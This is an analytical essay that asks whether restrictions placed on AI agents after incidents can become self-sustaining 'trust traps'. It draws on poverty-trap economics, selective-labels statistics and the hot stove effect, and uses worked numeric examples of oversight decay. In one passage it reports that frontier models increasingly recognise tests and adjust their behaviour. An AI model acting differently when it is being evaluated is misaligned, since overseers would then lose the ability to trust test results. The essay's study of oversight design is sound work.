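# Trust traps: can restrictions imposed after incidents keep AI systems less useful than they could safely be?

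## What a trust trap would be

Companies and regulators often respond to an AI system's failure by restricting what the system may do. A trust trap would exist if such a restriction cut off the evidence and practice people need to lift it, so the system stayed restricted even though it could safely do more.

Imagine an online retailer that lets an AI agent handle refunds. The agent reads each complaint, checks the order and pays the customer without human approval. One weekend it misreads a change in the returns policy and pays several hundred thousand dollars to customers who weren't owed refunds. The retailer withdraws the agent's authority to pay, and from then on the agent drafts a recommendation and a clerk decides. The engineers who built the monitoring dashboard move to other projects. The clerks accept or reject drafts without recording why, and the developer replaces the underlying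 model twice. A year later a manager asks whether the agent can be trusted to pay refunds again, and nobody has enough evidence to answer.

The first half of this story has real parallels. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the toilet paper company Who Gives A Crap shut down its customer-service agent after a typo in an email more than doubled the price of a customer's subscription and the agent confirmed the wrong price. The company found the root cause and dealt with it, and a spokesperson said it was still evaluating what role AI would play in customer support. A pause like that is prudent. It is harder to say what would make a restriction keep itself in place for years.

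### The model from economics

*Do Poverty Traps Exist?* (Kraay and McKenzie, 2014) describes a poverty trap as a set of self-reinforcing mechanisms through which present poverty causes future poverty. If such traps exist, much poverty is needless, because a different outcome is possible and a one-time effort could have lasting effects.

*Poverty Traps* (Bandiera, Burgess and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop. A household invests part of its earnings in productive capacity, such as livestock, schooling or health, and that capacity produces its later earnings. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, the change in a household's assets equals production minus consumption minus depreciation. At the level where production equals consumption plus depreciation, assets stay constant. If they also return to that level after a small loss or windfall, it is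 a steady state. A threshold is an unstable balance point. A household slightly below it loses assets until it reaches a low steady state, while one slightly above it accumulates assets until it reaches a high one. Two households with the same abilities can therefore end up one poor and the other comfortable, depending only on what they started with.

Economists still disagree about how many households are caught in poverty traps. Kraay and McKenzie judged the main types of trap rare, and *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps* (Karlan, Raswan and Udry, 2026) found no asset threshold in data from seven aid programmes. The trust trap is even less certain, because it is a hypothesis by analogy with poverty traps and has not been established for AI systems.

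### Carrying the parts over to AI oversight

An oversight regime is the set of rules, people and tools that decide what an AI system may do and check what it did. In the analogy, its main asset is oversight quality, meaning how well overseers tell harmful actions from harmless ones. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to step in.

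Seen this way, the asset can be measured, at least in principle. Suppose the refund agent makes 10,000 payments a month and 100 of them are wrong. If reviewers stop 80 of the wrong payments and 300 of the proper ones, they catch 80 percent of the harms with a false-alarm rate of about 3 percent. Two further measures are coverage, the share of payments that anyone checks, and delay, the time between a bad payment and its discovery. Gaube and colleagues trace effective oversight to human, technical and organisational factors that investment can improve, such as trained reviewers, readable logs, and enough time to use them.

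Permitted autonomy is the range of actions a system may take without prior human approval. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, distinguishes it from what the system is technically able to do and defines five levels of it. The refund agent began at the fourth level, where people set goals and limits but do not approve individual steps, and fell to the second, where an agent only advises, though its abilities stayed the same. Zheng and colleagues see it as an advantage that an organisation can raise or lower permission without reassessing capability. But it also means permission can stay low while a system improves, or high while it gets worse.

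The remaining parts of the analogy follow from these two.

| Poverty trap | Trust trap | The refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Oversight quality | How well reviewers and software catch wrong refunds |
| Income | Evidence from permitted work | Records of refunds the agent paid itself, and how they turned out |
| Investment | Staff, tools and tests | Reviewer training, the dashboard, trial runs |
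| Depreciation | Lost skill and outdated evidence | Engineers leave, and the developer replaces the model |
| Threshold | The oversight quality above which restored permission and better oversight support each other | The point at which the retailer would let the agent pay again and could keep checking it well |

Bandiera and colleagues' definition of productive capacity fits unevenly here. It covers any stock that earnings can buy, that accumulates, and that affects later earnings. Oversight quality accumulates, but it also erodes. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes how each jump in AI capability demands more skill from overseers while removing the practice they would need to develop it. Evidence can also become outdated. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates that cap an agent's autonomy for a given model, set of prompts and set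 of tools, so a new model would presumably need a new judgement.

When an AI system gains permissions by proving reliable, the quality of oversight affects the evidence available later. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) recommends this kind of policy, with people intervening less often as a system demonstrates reliability and a person approving and documenting each increase in autonomy. The analogy with a poverty trap is weak here because a household can spend its income on a cow, but a retailer cannot pay a reviewer's salary with a log of 10,000 correct refunds. The log is useful only for persuading someone who holds a budget, and a retailer with money could hire reviewers without it. Anyone who claims that a trust trap exists therefore needs to explain why nobody pays for the reviewers who could end it.

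### Why a feedback loop is not yet a trap

A trust trap requires more than a loop in which less permission leads to less evidence, less evidence to weaker oversight, and weaker oversight to less permission. Bandiera and colleagues likewise warn against inferring a trap from a loop alone in economics. A household in a loop may reach the same steady state, high or low, wherever it starts. A trap requires returns that rise steeply over some range, for instance because a useful investment can only be made all at once in a large amount.

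An invented example illustrates the difference. The retailer's oversight quality is scored from 0 to 100. Each month the score falls by a fifth as staff leave and software changes. It also rises by 2 points from routine training, plus a tenth of the score at the start of the month, because better reviewers learn more from the cases they see. This is a feedback loop, but the score still settles at 20 from any starting point.

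Now suppose the retailer lets the agent pay refunds itself only when the score is at least 30, and reviewing those payments adds another 4 points a month. A score that starts at 29 still falls to 20, while one that starts at 31 rises to 60. The same agent at the same retailer can end up at either level, depending only on its starting score.

Bandiera and colleagues reserve the word "trap" for cases with at least two steady states, though they note that other economists also use it for a single low one. They prefer the narrower usage because two steady states can justify a large one-off transfer, whereas a single low one means that people need regular support. The narrower usage suits AI oversight for a similar reason. A trust trap, then, is a restricted state that sustains itself although a less restricted and equally safe state could also sustain itself. If the less restricted state would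 last but cause more harm, the restriction is not a trap, because it prevents that harm.

### Four explanations of a lasting restriction

*Why do people stay poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passing misfortune, lasting disadvantage and a true trap, and stresses that all three can coexist in one population. For AI systems, slow recovery should be a separate category, which makes four possibilities.

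The refund agent may really be unsafe, perhaps because it misreads every policy change in ways no reviewer could catch in time. Economists would call such a flaw a trait, and the remedy is to keep the restriction while the developer repairs or replaces the agent. Software's traits are less permanent than people's, so the judgement that the agent is unsafe holds for one version and may not hold for the next.

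Or incidents may keep recurring. The agent regains its authority, then loses it again after a faulty data feed or a wave of fraud. Each restriction is short, but together they fill the year. In this case, the retailer should address the causes of these shocks and limit the loss from each one, for example with a daily cap on payments.

Slow recovery is the easiest to mistake for a trap. Suppose the extra 4 points a month in the example above came from a test suite, whatever the agent's permission. The score would then have a single steady state, at 60. If an incident cut the score to 10, it would recover to about 24 after three months, which looks much like being stuck at 20, and to about 46 after a year. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern among AI agents that check one another's work. After a failure, trust returned gradually, and more slowly than it had formed. The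 remedy is to wait, or to do more of the ordinary testing that already works. A one-off effort would shorten the wait without changing the final score.

A restriction sustains itself only in a trap, so only there would a one-off intervention have a lasting effect. Such an intervention, called a big push, has to be large enough to carry the system past its threshold. For example, the retailer might pay for three months of full review while the agent issues small refunds. If the diagnosis of a trap is right, oversight then stays good without further funding, unless the push was too small, in which case the gain fades.

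Seeing a trust trap where there is none can do more harm than missing a real one. An aid agency that wrongly diagnoses a poverty trap mostly wastes a transfer, but a company that makes the same mistake about an AI system may hand authority back to a system that lost it for good reason, and other people bear the harm. If the system handles refunds, the harm is financial, but Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent that issues control commands to an industrial chemical process, where nobody can reverse a bad action. It therefore seems right to put the burden of proof on whoever claims a trap, and to gather evidence under close review before restoring authority. However, if overseers mistake a trap for a lasting trait of the system, useful work goes undone, and the restriction itself keeps them from discovering their mistake.

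Records pooled across many systems can make a trap appear where there is none or hide a real one. Balboni and colleagues show that a mix of productive and unproductive households can produce the statistical pattern of a poverty trap even when no household is in one. The same could happen with a hundred restricted agents if half are safe and soon regain their authority, while the other half are dangerous and never do. Conversely, if most agents recover quickly, the pooled records could hide the few that are trapped.

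### Safe usefulness and why it is hard to observe

To tell an unsafe system from one in a trap, overseers need to estimate its safe usefulness, which is the most useful work it could do within an agreed limit on harm, with the best oversight available. The retailer might accept $5,000 a month in wrong payments. With good reviewers and alerts, the agent might stay within that limit while paying every refund under $200 by itself. If so, an agent that only writes drafts is well below its safe usefulness. If paying those refunds itself would exceed the limit even with the best oversight the retailer could arrange, drafting may be the most it should do.

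The restriction hides much of the evidence for such an estimate. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives lending and hiring as examples. A bank sees whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees job performance only among the people it hires. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that when a defendant is denied bail, no one sees what they would have done if free, and researchers can infer this only by making assumptions. More data of the same kind may not help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which a decision rule accepts only one type of case, and every accepted case turns out well. The decision-maker learns nothing about the rejected types, however long the rule runs.

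The refund agent is easier to evaluate than a rejected borrower, because clerks still see its drafts and can compare them with their own decisions. But clerks can't tell from drafts whether customers would learn to exploit an agent that pays refunds by itself, or how many refunds one misreading would affect over a weekend before anyone checked. Five hundred good drafts are also little evidence about whether the agent makes one ruinous mistake in 10,000 cases.

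Tests can fill part of the gap, though less reliably than one would like. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that frontier models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. The institute's full report, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews, and the experts disagreed about how much staged tests of misbehaviour reveal.

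The best attainable oversight can also change. AISI identifies more than twenty ways current oversight methods could degrade, and warns that some of the loss could go unnoticed because many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked. A year-old estimate of how useful an agent could safely be may therefore be too high today, even if the agent has had no further incidents.

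## Field studies of poverty traps and the tests they use

Economists have searched household data for poverty traps for more than twenty years and still disagree about what they have found. Much of the disagreement is about method. Anyone testing whether an AI system is in a trust trap would face the same problems with less data.

### Reading a transition curve

Most of these studies rely on a transition curve, which plots a household's assets some years later against its present assets. The two are equal along the 45-degree diagonal. Households gain assets where the curve lies above the diagonal and lose them where it lies below.

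A crossing is a steady state if the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it, because households on either side move towards that point. If the curve passes from below to above, households move away from the crossing, which makes it a threshold. An S-shaped curve can cross three times, at a low steady state, a threshold and a high steady state. A curve that rises steeply at first and then flattens has a single stable crossing, so every household on it moves towards the same level.

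Balboni and colleagues write the curve for one household as K(t+1) = s × A × f(K(t)) + (1 − δ) × K(t). K stands for assets, s for the share of earnings the household saves, A for its productivity, f for how output depends on assets, and δ for the share of assets lost to wear or death. The curve can be S-shaped if output rises more than proportionally with assets over some range, or if richer households save a larger share.

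The curve can also have a jump. For the retailer imagined earlier, next month's oversight score is 0.9 times this month's plus 2 when this month's score is below 30, and 0.9 times this month's plus 6 when it is 30 or higher. The first line meets the diagonal at 20 and the second at 60. At 30 the curve jumps from just below the diagonal to above it. Balboni and colleagues describe the same shape for a household that must buy one large asset before it can enter a better occupation.

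Thresholds are hard to observe because cases near them soon move away. Under the retailer's rule, an agent that starts with a score of 29 is near 22 after a year, and one that starts at 31 is near 52. An auditor would then find two clusters and almost nothing around 30, the only region where the threshold could be detected. An outside shock has to move cases there. Karlan and colleagues point out that such shocks must be large enough to move households near the threshold but small enough not to obscure the curve. They are also uncommon. In the Bangladeshi villages that Balboni and colleagues studied, only 5.9 percent of poor households outside the aid programme had a gain as large as the programme's transfer.

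### Herders with one way to make a living

The best early evidence comes from cattle herders in southern Ethiopia. *Stochastic wealth dynamics and risk management among a poor population* (Lybbert, Barrett and colleagues, 2004) used 17 years of herd histories from 55 households. Rainfall mattered, but factors specific to each household, including the size of its herd, accounted for most of the variation in how herds grew or shrank.

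Lybbert and colleagues found stable herd sizes of one animal and of 40 to 75 animals, with a threshold at 10 to 15. They explained the threshold by the number of cattle a family needs to live from a herd that moves with the water and pasture, which is somewhat more than two per person. Families with fewer animals settled, grew crops and kept a milk cow. The average household had 6 to 6.5 people, and two cattle for each of six people is 12, which is within the estimated range. This agreement is arguably better evidence for the threshold than the estimated curve, which rests on few households.

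Kraay and McKenzie considered these herders the closest real match to the theory, but an unusual case. Their 2014 review concluded that truly stagnant incomes, which standard trap models predict, are "quite rare". Among 110 countries, the fifth that were poorest in 1960 grew by an average of 2.2 percent per person per year over the next fifty years, slightly faster than the 1.9 percent average for all 110. Studies of households in China, Hungary, Russia, Pakistan and other parts of Ethiopia found no trap, while studies in South Africa and in remote parts of Kenya and Madagascar did. Most of these studies followed people for six years or less and relied on error-prone surveys, so Kraay and McKenzie did not consider them conclusive either way.

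They had a better argument for why traps should be rare. The herders had only one productive activity, and it worked well only above a minimum size. Most poor people have more options, many of which need little money. In a survey of 2,200 small urban businesses in Sri Lanka, 10 percent had started with $100 or less. Someone who can start small and reinvest the profit in a slightly larger activity does not need a big push. Karlan and colleagues call such intermediate steps "bridge" investments and argue that a threshold can exist only where they are missing. Likewise, if a company can restore an AI agent's permissions in small steps, and each step yields enough evidence to justify the next, there should be no threshold.

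### A cow for 3,000 households

The current dispute concerns an experiment in rural Bangladesh. BRAC, a Bangladeshi development organisation, gave very poor women a productive asset worth about $490, along with training and temporary help with living costs. (Dollar figures for Bangladesh are adjusted for local prices.) Of the several assets on offer, 91 percent of the women chose a cow. Researchers randomly selected 20 of 40 areas to receive the programme in 2007, while the rest waited. They followed about 6,000 very poor households through five surveys, the last in 2018, and lost touch with 14 percent of them.

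In a 2022 analysis, Balboni and colleagues found that before the programme, households in these villages clustered around two levels of productive assets, about $15 and about $35,000, with hardly anyone in between. The transfer moved more than 3,000 households from the lower cluster into the gap, where a threshold might lie and where researchers usually have no observations.

The transition curve for the 3,292 treated households in the analysis crossed the diagonal from below at $504, slightly more than the $488 price of a typical cow. Over four years, households that started below that level, counting the transfer, lost 14 percent of their assets on average, while those above it gained 16 percent. By 2018 the gap in productive assets between the two groups had widened by about $540. The upper group lagged in consumption in the early years, apparently because it was reinvesting, but had pulled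 ahead by 2018. Balboni and colleagues note that if they had stopped at four years, the trapped households would have seemed better off in consumption.

They thought the most plausible mechanism was that some households lacked another asset they needed to earn enough from the cow. The difference between the typical transfer and the threshold was about $16, roughly the price of a cart or a shed. A household with a cart could sell milk at distant markets. A household without one could not rent one for a day or borrow to buy one, so it earned too little to keep the cow well fed, or sold the cow. But they could not rule out other mechanisms, such as better food or lower stress.

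The researchers randomised who received a cow but not what each household already owned, and households that owned more may have differed in other ways. Balboni and colleagues checked for this in several ways. In the control areas, households with more assets tended to lose them, and nothing changed at the level corresponding to the threshold. The S shape remained after they adjusted for education, health and age. They also estimated separate thresholds for different kinds of household, such as those that saved more. Among households with equal starting assets, those above the threshold for their kind did better.

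Even on this evidence, the escape was modest. David McKenzie, who co-wrote the 2014 review, observed in the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally* that the upper steady state was only about $800, compared with $410 for the lower one. On that reading, the trap explains why some poor people are slightly less poor than others.

### How the arithmetic changes the answer

Karlan and colleagues drew the same curve for seven similar programmes, in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and a different part of Bangladesh. No curve convincingly crossed from below. From every starting level, average assets grew in Peru and Bangladesh and shrank in Ghana and India. In the other three countries the curve crossed from above, as it would with a single steady state. They do not take this as proof that no trap exists, because the data may be too noisy or the transfers may have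 left nearly everyone on the same side of a threshold.

They then returned to the original Bangladeshi data and found that the crossing depended on how one handles zeros. Economists often take logarithms of assets so that equal percentage changes count equally. But zero has no logarithm, and 8.4 percent of households reported no assets in 2011. Balboni and colleagues had therefore divided assets by 1,000 taka ($54) and added 1 before taking the logarithm, which is equivalent to adding 1,000 taka to every household's assets.

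Such a choice can change whether households appear to gain or lose on average. Suppose ten households each have assets of 10,000 taka. Nine double their assets and the other loses everything, so average assets rise by 8,000 taka. If a researcher adds 1 taka to each value before taking logarithms, each doubling counts as a gain of 0.7 and the single collapse as a loss of 9.2, so the households appear to have become poorer on average. Karlan and colleagues tried five versions on the real data.

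| Measure of assets (x, in taka) | Change recorded when a household falls from 10,000 to zero | Average transition curve |
|---|---|---|
| x | −10,000 | Above the diagonal throughout |
| log(x/10,000 + 1) | −0.7 | Above the diagonal throughout |
| log(x/1,000 + 1) | −2.4 | Crosses from below at 9,309 taka ($504) |
| log(x/100 + 1) | −4.6 | Does not cross |
| log(x + 1) | −9.2 | Below the diagonal throughout |

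Every row covers the same households, and each household moves in the same direction in every row. The rows differ only in how much weight the worst losses get. Karlan and colleagues argue that adding 100 taka is more defensible than adding 1,000, because other surveys suggest that even very poor rural households own hand tools worth about 100 taka. The threshold disappears when 100 taka is added.

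### Counting gains and losses

Raj Arunachalam and Ajay Shenoy proposed a test in 2017 that avoids this problem. As Karlan and colleagues describe it, the researcher groups households by their current assets and records what share of each group later gained assets. If there is a single steady state, that share keeps falling as assets rise, because households below the steady state tend to gain and those above it tend to lose. If there is a trap, the share jumps upwards at the threshold. The test counts only whether each household gained, not how much, so neither taking logarithms nor a few extreme cases can change the result.

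Arunachalam and Shenoy used 30 years of data on rural households in India, and Balboni and colleagues list their study among those that found no S-shaped pattern. Inequality can last without such a pattern, because one group of households can converge to a low level and another to a high one, with no threshold that a transfer could lift a household over.

The test does show a jump in Bangladesh. About 55 percent of households just below $504 had gained after four years, compared with about 75 percent of those just above. But Karlan and colleagues attribute much of the jump to location. The original study valued each cow at the median price around the local BRAC office, which ranged from 7,500 to 12,000 taka. Nearly half the households lived where a cow alone was worth more than the threshold, so they counted as above it even if they owned nothing else. Among the 1,549 households with no reported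 assets of their own, the local cow price alone put 769 above the threshold and 780 below. This counts against the theory that a cart or a shed made the difference.

Areas with expensive cows were generally wealthier and better educated, had more electricity and suffered less river erosion. When Karlan and colleagues drew separate curves for areas with high and low cow prices, the steep section disappeared from both. In the control group, where nobody had yet received a cow, poor households in high-price areas also accumulated assets faster.

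The evidence for their own alternative is incomplete. When they put the threshold and the local cow price into one regression, starting above the threshold no longer had a statistically significant effect on productive assets after eleven years, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the effect found in the original study. Average growth differed between areas, but location predicted very little of an individual household's later wealth.

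### The authors' reply

Balboni and colleagues responded in May 2026, agreeing that the curve's position depends on the transformation. They explain that, under certain assumptions about how ability varies, a curve in plain taka describes a household of mean productivity, while a curve in logarithms describes one of median productivity. A few very productive households can therefore lift the first curve above the diagonal even if the typical household faces a threshold. The team also tried another treatment of zeros, crediting each household with at least the cheapest asset that any poor household in its subdistrict owned. The curve again crossed the diagonal from below, so two reasonable ways of handling the same zeros give opposite answers.

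More broadly, they argue that a transition curve cannot establish whether a poverty trap exists when households differ in ways researchers cannot see, because a mixture of household types can create an S shape or hide one. They rely instead on the comparison between randomly chosen treatment and control areas, and on the divergence over eleven years. They also cite a test by Mo Alloush and Michael Carter that allows for a mixture of trapped and recovering households and supports the original conclusion on the same data.

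On cow prices, they argue that Arunachalam and Shenoy's test rejects convergence to a single level in both the high-price and low-price areas. The results from Karlan and colleagues partly support this. The test rejects convergence when they divide households into ten equal-sized groups, but not when they divide them into equally wide bands of assets.

The random assignment shows that the programme helped households a lot, and Karlan and colleagues confirm the large average gains in assets, income and consumption. Random assignment alone cannot locate a threshold, because nobody randomised whether households started just below or just above $504. The $504 figure looks fragile on present evidence, and it is still unclear whether some of these households were trapped at another level.

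### Randomising the size of the push

An experiment in southern Egypt came closer to the test needed to resolve the dispute. Assaad, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *How Big Does a “Big Push” Need to Be?*, randomly assigned 435 small clusters of homes, with 3,469 poor households, to a full transfer worth about $700, a half transfer or nothing. The half-transfer group also received less cash support and fewer home visits than the full-transfer group.

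Two households that start with the same assets can end up on opposite sides of a threshold if one receives a full transfer and the other receives half. The household above the threshold should then keep accumulating assets, while the one below it should fall back. The test therefore compares growth in assets after the transfer, excluding the transfer itself. The amounts were assigned at random, so differences in talent or location should balance out.

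Assaad and colleagues found no sign of a threshold. After 40 months, the full transfer had raised total assets by 13,161 Egyptian pounds and the half transfer by 8,156, compared with an average of 6,654 in the control group. Monthly consumption rose by 240 pounds with the full transfer and 276 with the half transfer. Across nine-tenths of the range of starting assets, estimated growth after the transfer was slightly lower with the full amount.

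They also checked what they would have concluded without randomising the size of the transfer. Among households that received the same transfer, those that had owned more beforehand tended to accumulate more afterwards, which would have looked consistent with a trap. The Bangladeshi threshold is based on a comparison of that kind.

The Egyptian test also has limits. It cannot detect a threshold below the half transfer, has little statistical power among the better-off households, and could miss a threshold that affects only a narrow range. A cow cost about five times the half transfer, so even the full transfer could not buy one, and a threshold at that price would have been out of reach for most participants. However, some households in both groups used their sheep and goats to move up to larger animals, which suggests that bridge investments were available.

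A cheaper programme in Ethiopia did less well. *Can simpler cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver* (International Food Policy Research Institute, 2026) reports modest gains in savings and livestock income but no sustained improvement in consumption or food security. A trap would make the effects of a small push fade, but so would frequent droughts or weak returns to livestock. Karlan and colleagues and Assaad and colleagues both cite an earlier Ethiopian programme of the standard, more generous kind whose effects also faded. Assaad and colleagues add that its control group caught up over time, which is evidence against a trap.

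Lasting gains are ambiguous too, because these programmes combine an asset with training, coaching and help with saving. Karlan and colleagues cite a study in which a version with strong psychological and social support but no cash lump sum did about as well as the full package. A household can therefore keep its gains for years without having crossed an asset threshold.

### Below the threshold but not trapped

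Both sides agree that an average curve hides differences between households. Jee, in *Escaping the Poverty Trap*, tried to estimate these differences directly from 27 randomised cash and asset programmes covering 75,000 households in 17 countries. Jee used the random transfers to estimate how much households produce at each level of assets, then estimated how much they consume, given their assets, ability and recent luck. Together these estimates give a transition curve for each type of household, and a simulation then shows whether that type has one steady state or several.

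The average curve had several steady states in 60 percent of the studies, but only about a quarter of households in a typical study were trapped. That share ranged from 10 to 26 percent across versions of the analysis. Some households below the average threshold cut their consumption, saved for a cow or a sewing machine, and crossed it without help. Others were so unproductive that they had only a low steady state, and the effect of even a large transfer would eventually have faded.

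Jee's evidence supports the idea that the threshold comes from a large, indivisible purchase. Households just above the estimated threshold were 42 percent more likely to own a cow than those just below it, while chicken ownership hardly differed. Jee's average threshold for Bangladesh was $547, close to the original estimate of $504.

These estimates depend on strong assumptions. Jee assumes that greater ability raises output by the same proportion at every level of assets, and that income histories contain enough information to separate ability from luck. Jee acknowledges that nobody can test the second assumption directly. Assaad and colleagues object that the method still compares households with different levels of assets, a comparison that would have given the wrong answer in Egypt. Jee's distinction between being below a threshold and being trapped is still sound, even if the figure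 of a quarter is wrong.

### Five tests for a trust trap

The methods in these studies suggest five tests for AI oversight. The first four need many comparable deployments, but the history of one restricted system can provide evidence for the fifth.

1. Similar cases settle at two different levels. To show this, researchers need deployments that match in model, task and potential harm but began with different oversight quality. They must follow them until neither group is still changing. If the better-overseen deployments all belong to richer companies or safer industries, the two levels may have the same explanation as the cow prices.

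2. A threshold separates the two levels. This requires at least two measurements of oversight quality in each of many deployments, including a good number that start near the suspected threshold. Few will be there by chance, so researchers would have to place some there in a trial or find an outside event that did. The share of deployments that later improve should jump at the threshold, however the researchers group the data. The choice of scale also needs checking. A rise in the share of harms caught from 99.8 to 99.9 percent is a tiny gain on one scale and a halving of missed harms on another.

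3. A one-off push has a lasting effect. Researchers need comparable deployments that did not receive the push, preferably chosen by lottery, and measurements long after the extra staff and money have gone. A short study could mistake slow convergence for an escape. Suppose the retailer's extra 4 points a month come from a test suite, whatever an agent's permission, so that every score heads for 60. Two agents both score 10, and a push lifts one of them to 40. That agent will still be about 8 points ahead a year later, although both will end up at the same level.

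4. Smaller pushes fade. The data must come from at least two sizes of push, assigned at random, and the comparison should be of what happens after each push ends. If half the effort produces half the lasting gain or more, as in Egypt, there is probably no threshold between the two sizes. A trial of a small push alone, like the cheaper Ethiopian programme, cannot distinguish a trap from an intervention that simply did little.

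5. Someone can show the mechanism. This takes dated records showing that the restriction reduced the available evidence, that the loss of evidence lowered oversight quality, and that low oversight quality, not a known defect in the system, kept the restriction in place. The records should also cover the smaller steps that were open to the overseers, such as supervised trials or permission for low-value actions. For the Ethiopian herders, the minimum size of a mobile herd explained why small steps did not work. A trust trap needs an equally concrete explanation.

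## Models of one overseer learning from a restricted system

In the simplest mechanism that could keep a safe system restricted, a single overseer stops using whatever has gone badly and so never learns that it was better than it looked. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) called this bias the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

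### Why low estimates last longer than high ones

*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, uses restaurants as its example. A diner who happens to have a good first meal at a mediocre restaurant goes back and discovers the mistake, but one who happens to have a bad first meal at a good restaurant stays away and never finds out. Later experience therefore corrects estimates that were too high, while estimates that were too low tend to persist. Denrell and March showed that this bias works against risky and novel alternatives in particular, and newly deployed AI agents are usually both risky and novel.

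They also found that overseers who learn more slowly, less precisely or with a poorer memory are less prone to the bias, because they give unlucky alternatives more chances, but they also persist longer with alternatives that really are bad.

Computer scientists study the same asymmetry under the name "apple tasting", because a taster finds out whether an apple is bad only by biting into it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, analysed a learner who classifies cases one at a time and sees the right answer only after saying yes. They compared this learner with one who always sees the answer, assuming that some rule available to both would classify every case correctly. With full feedback, the number of mistakes over T cases either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to T. With one-sided feedback, it can also grow with the square root of T. An overseer who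 approves an AI system's actions one by one gets one-sided feedback, as in the selective labels problem.

Many restrictions reduce a system's use without ending it, so the overseer still gets some evidence. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) showed that the bias can still be substantial in the short run. In one example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The learner then draws ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. Across many learners, the average of all the payoffs a learner has seen has a mean of −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7 percent of learners end up with a negative average.

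This happens because a bad start keeps more weight in the overall average than a good one. If the first two payoffs average +1, ten more draws pull the overall average down to about one-sixth, but if they average −1, only one more draw follows and the average stays at about minus two-thirds. Denrell proved that the average is too low for any distribution of payoffs, as long as a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample. The bias is larger when payoffs vary more, and it disappears as the samples grow.

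A more careful learner would use Bayesian updating, which gives less weight to small samples. Denrell found that the beliefs of such learners are correct on average, but that most of these learners are still too pessimistic. In a version of the example where the true mean also varies around zero, 53.4 percent of Bayesian learners ended with a negative belief, and 57.7 percent did when individual payoffs had five times the variance. The average is still correct because the optimists have larger samples and so hold stronger beliefs. In *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, Le Mens and Denrell (2011) proved that systematic errors can arise even when people know exactly how their sample came about and process it perfectly. Warning overseers about the hot stove effect would therefore not be enough to correct it, because they would also need more evidence about the restricted system.

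Denrell's results about the majority of learners assume that good and bad surprises are equally likely, so they do not apply directly to AI incidents, where serious failures are usually rare. A system that fails on 1 percent of its tasks has an 82 percent chance of completing the first 20 without a failure, so most of its overseers will start out too confident, and the hot stove effect matters for the minority who see an early failure.

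### An illustration with two early failures

In a hypothetical example, an AI system fails on 1 percent of its tasks. Its overseer tolerates a failure rate of up to 2 percent but does not know the true rate. The overseer starts as if they had already seen one failure in 100 tasks, so after k failures in n more tasks, they estimate the failure rate as (1 + k)/(100 + n). If the estimate exceeds 2 percent, the overseer stops the system.

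Suppose two of the first 20 tasks fail. The estimate is then 3/120, or 2.5 percent, and the overseer stops a system that is well within the limit. Another 30 tasks without a failure would have lowered the estimate to 3/150, or 2 percent. But a stopped system performs no tasks, so the estimate stays at 2.5 percent permanently.

This kind of bad luck is fairly common. A second failure in the first 49 tasks triggers a stop, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.99^49 − 49 × 0.01 × 0.99^48, or about 8.6 percent. Later clusters of failures, such as a third failure before task 100, can also trigger a stop. Over an unlimited run, the overseer would stop about 17 percent of systems like this one.

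If the overseer lets through one task in 20 instead of none, collecting the 30 clean tasks takes 600 incoming tasks, provided there are no further failures. Allowing for such failures, the average wait is 60 permitted tasks, or 1,200 incoming ones. Recovery is 20 times slower than under full use, but it eventually happens, so only the full stop creates a trap.

The overseer's rule is still reasonable. Within 49 tasks, it would stop 59 percent of systems that fail on 4 percent of tasks, and it would eventually stop all of them. If half of all systems fail on 1 percent of tasks and half on 4 percent, about one in seven of the stopped systems is safe. The overseer can know this proportion without knowing which of the stopped systems are safe. Waiting for a third failure would reduce wrongful stops in the first 49 tasks from 8.6 to 1.3 percent, but it would also reduce justified stops from 59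 to 31 percent, which is the tradeoff that Denrell and March described.

In this example, evidence never goes out of date. Ten clean tests a year would lift the stop after three years, so a series of small efforts works as well as one large effort. A trap requires a large effort only if some of the progress from each small effort is lost before the next.

### When oversight quality wears away

A second illustration adds this decay, using a rule like the retailer's but with different numbers. Let q be oversight quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Each period, a fifth of it is lost. Working with the restricted system adds 0.04, so next period's quality is 0.8q + 0.04. The overseer learns more from wide use, so quality becomes 0.8q + 0.16. However, the overseer allows wide use only if q is at least 0.5.

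The steady state under restriction solves q = 0.8q + 0.04, so q = 0.2. Under wide use, the same steps give q = 0.8. Both states sustain themselves because 0.2 is below the bar and 0.8 is above it.

Suppose the overseer's quality is 0.2 and a one-off investment in staff and tools raises it to 0.55. That is enough to allow wide use, and quality keeps rising, to 0.60, 0.64 and eventually 0.8. If the investment raises quality only to 0.45, the restriction stays in place, and quality falls to 0.40, then 0.36, and eventually returns to 0.2.

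The length of a suspension matters for the same reason. Suppose quality is 0.8 when an incident triggers a fixed-term suspension. Quality drops to 0.68 after one period, 0.58 after two, 0.51 after three and 0.45 after four. If the suspension ends after three periods, the overseer can still restore wide use, and quality recovers. After four, quality is too low for the overseer to restore wide use, and the suspension becomes permanent without any further incident.

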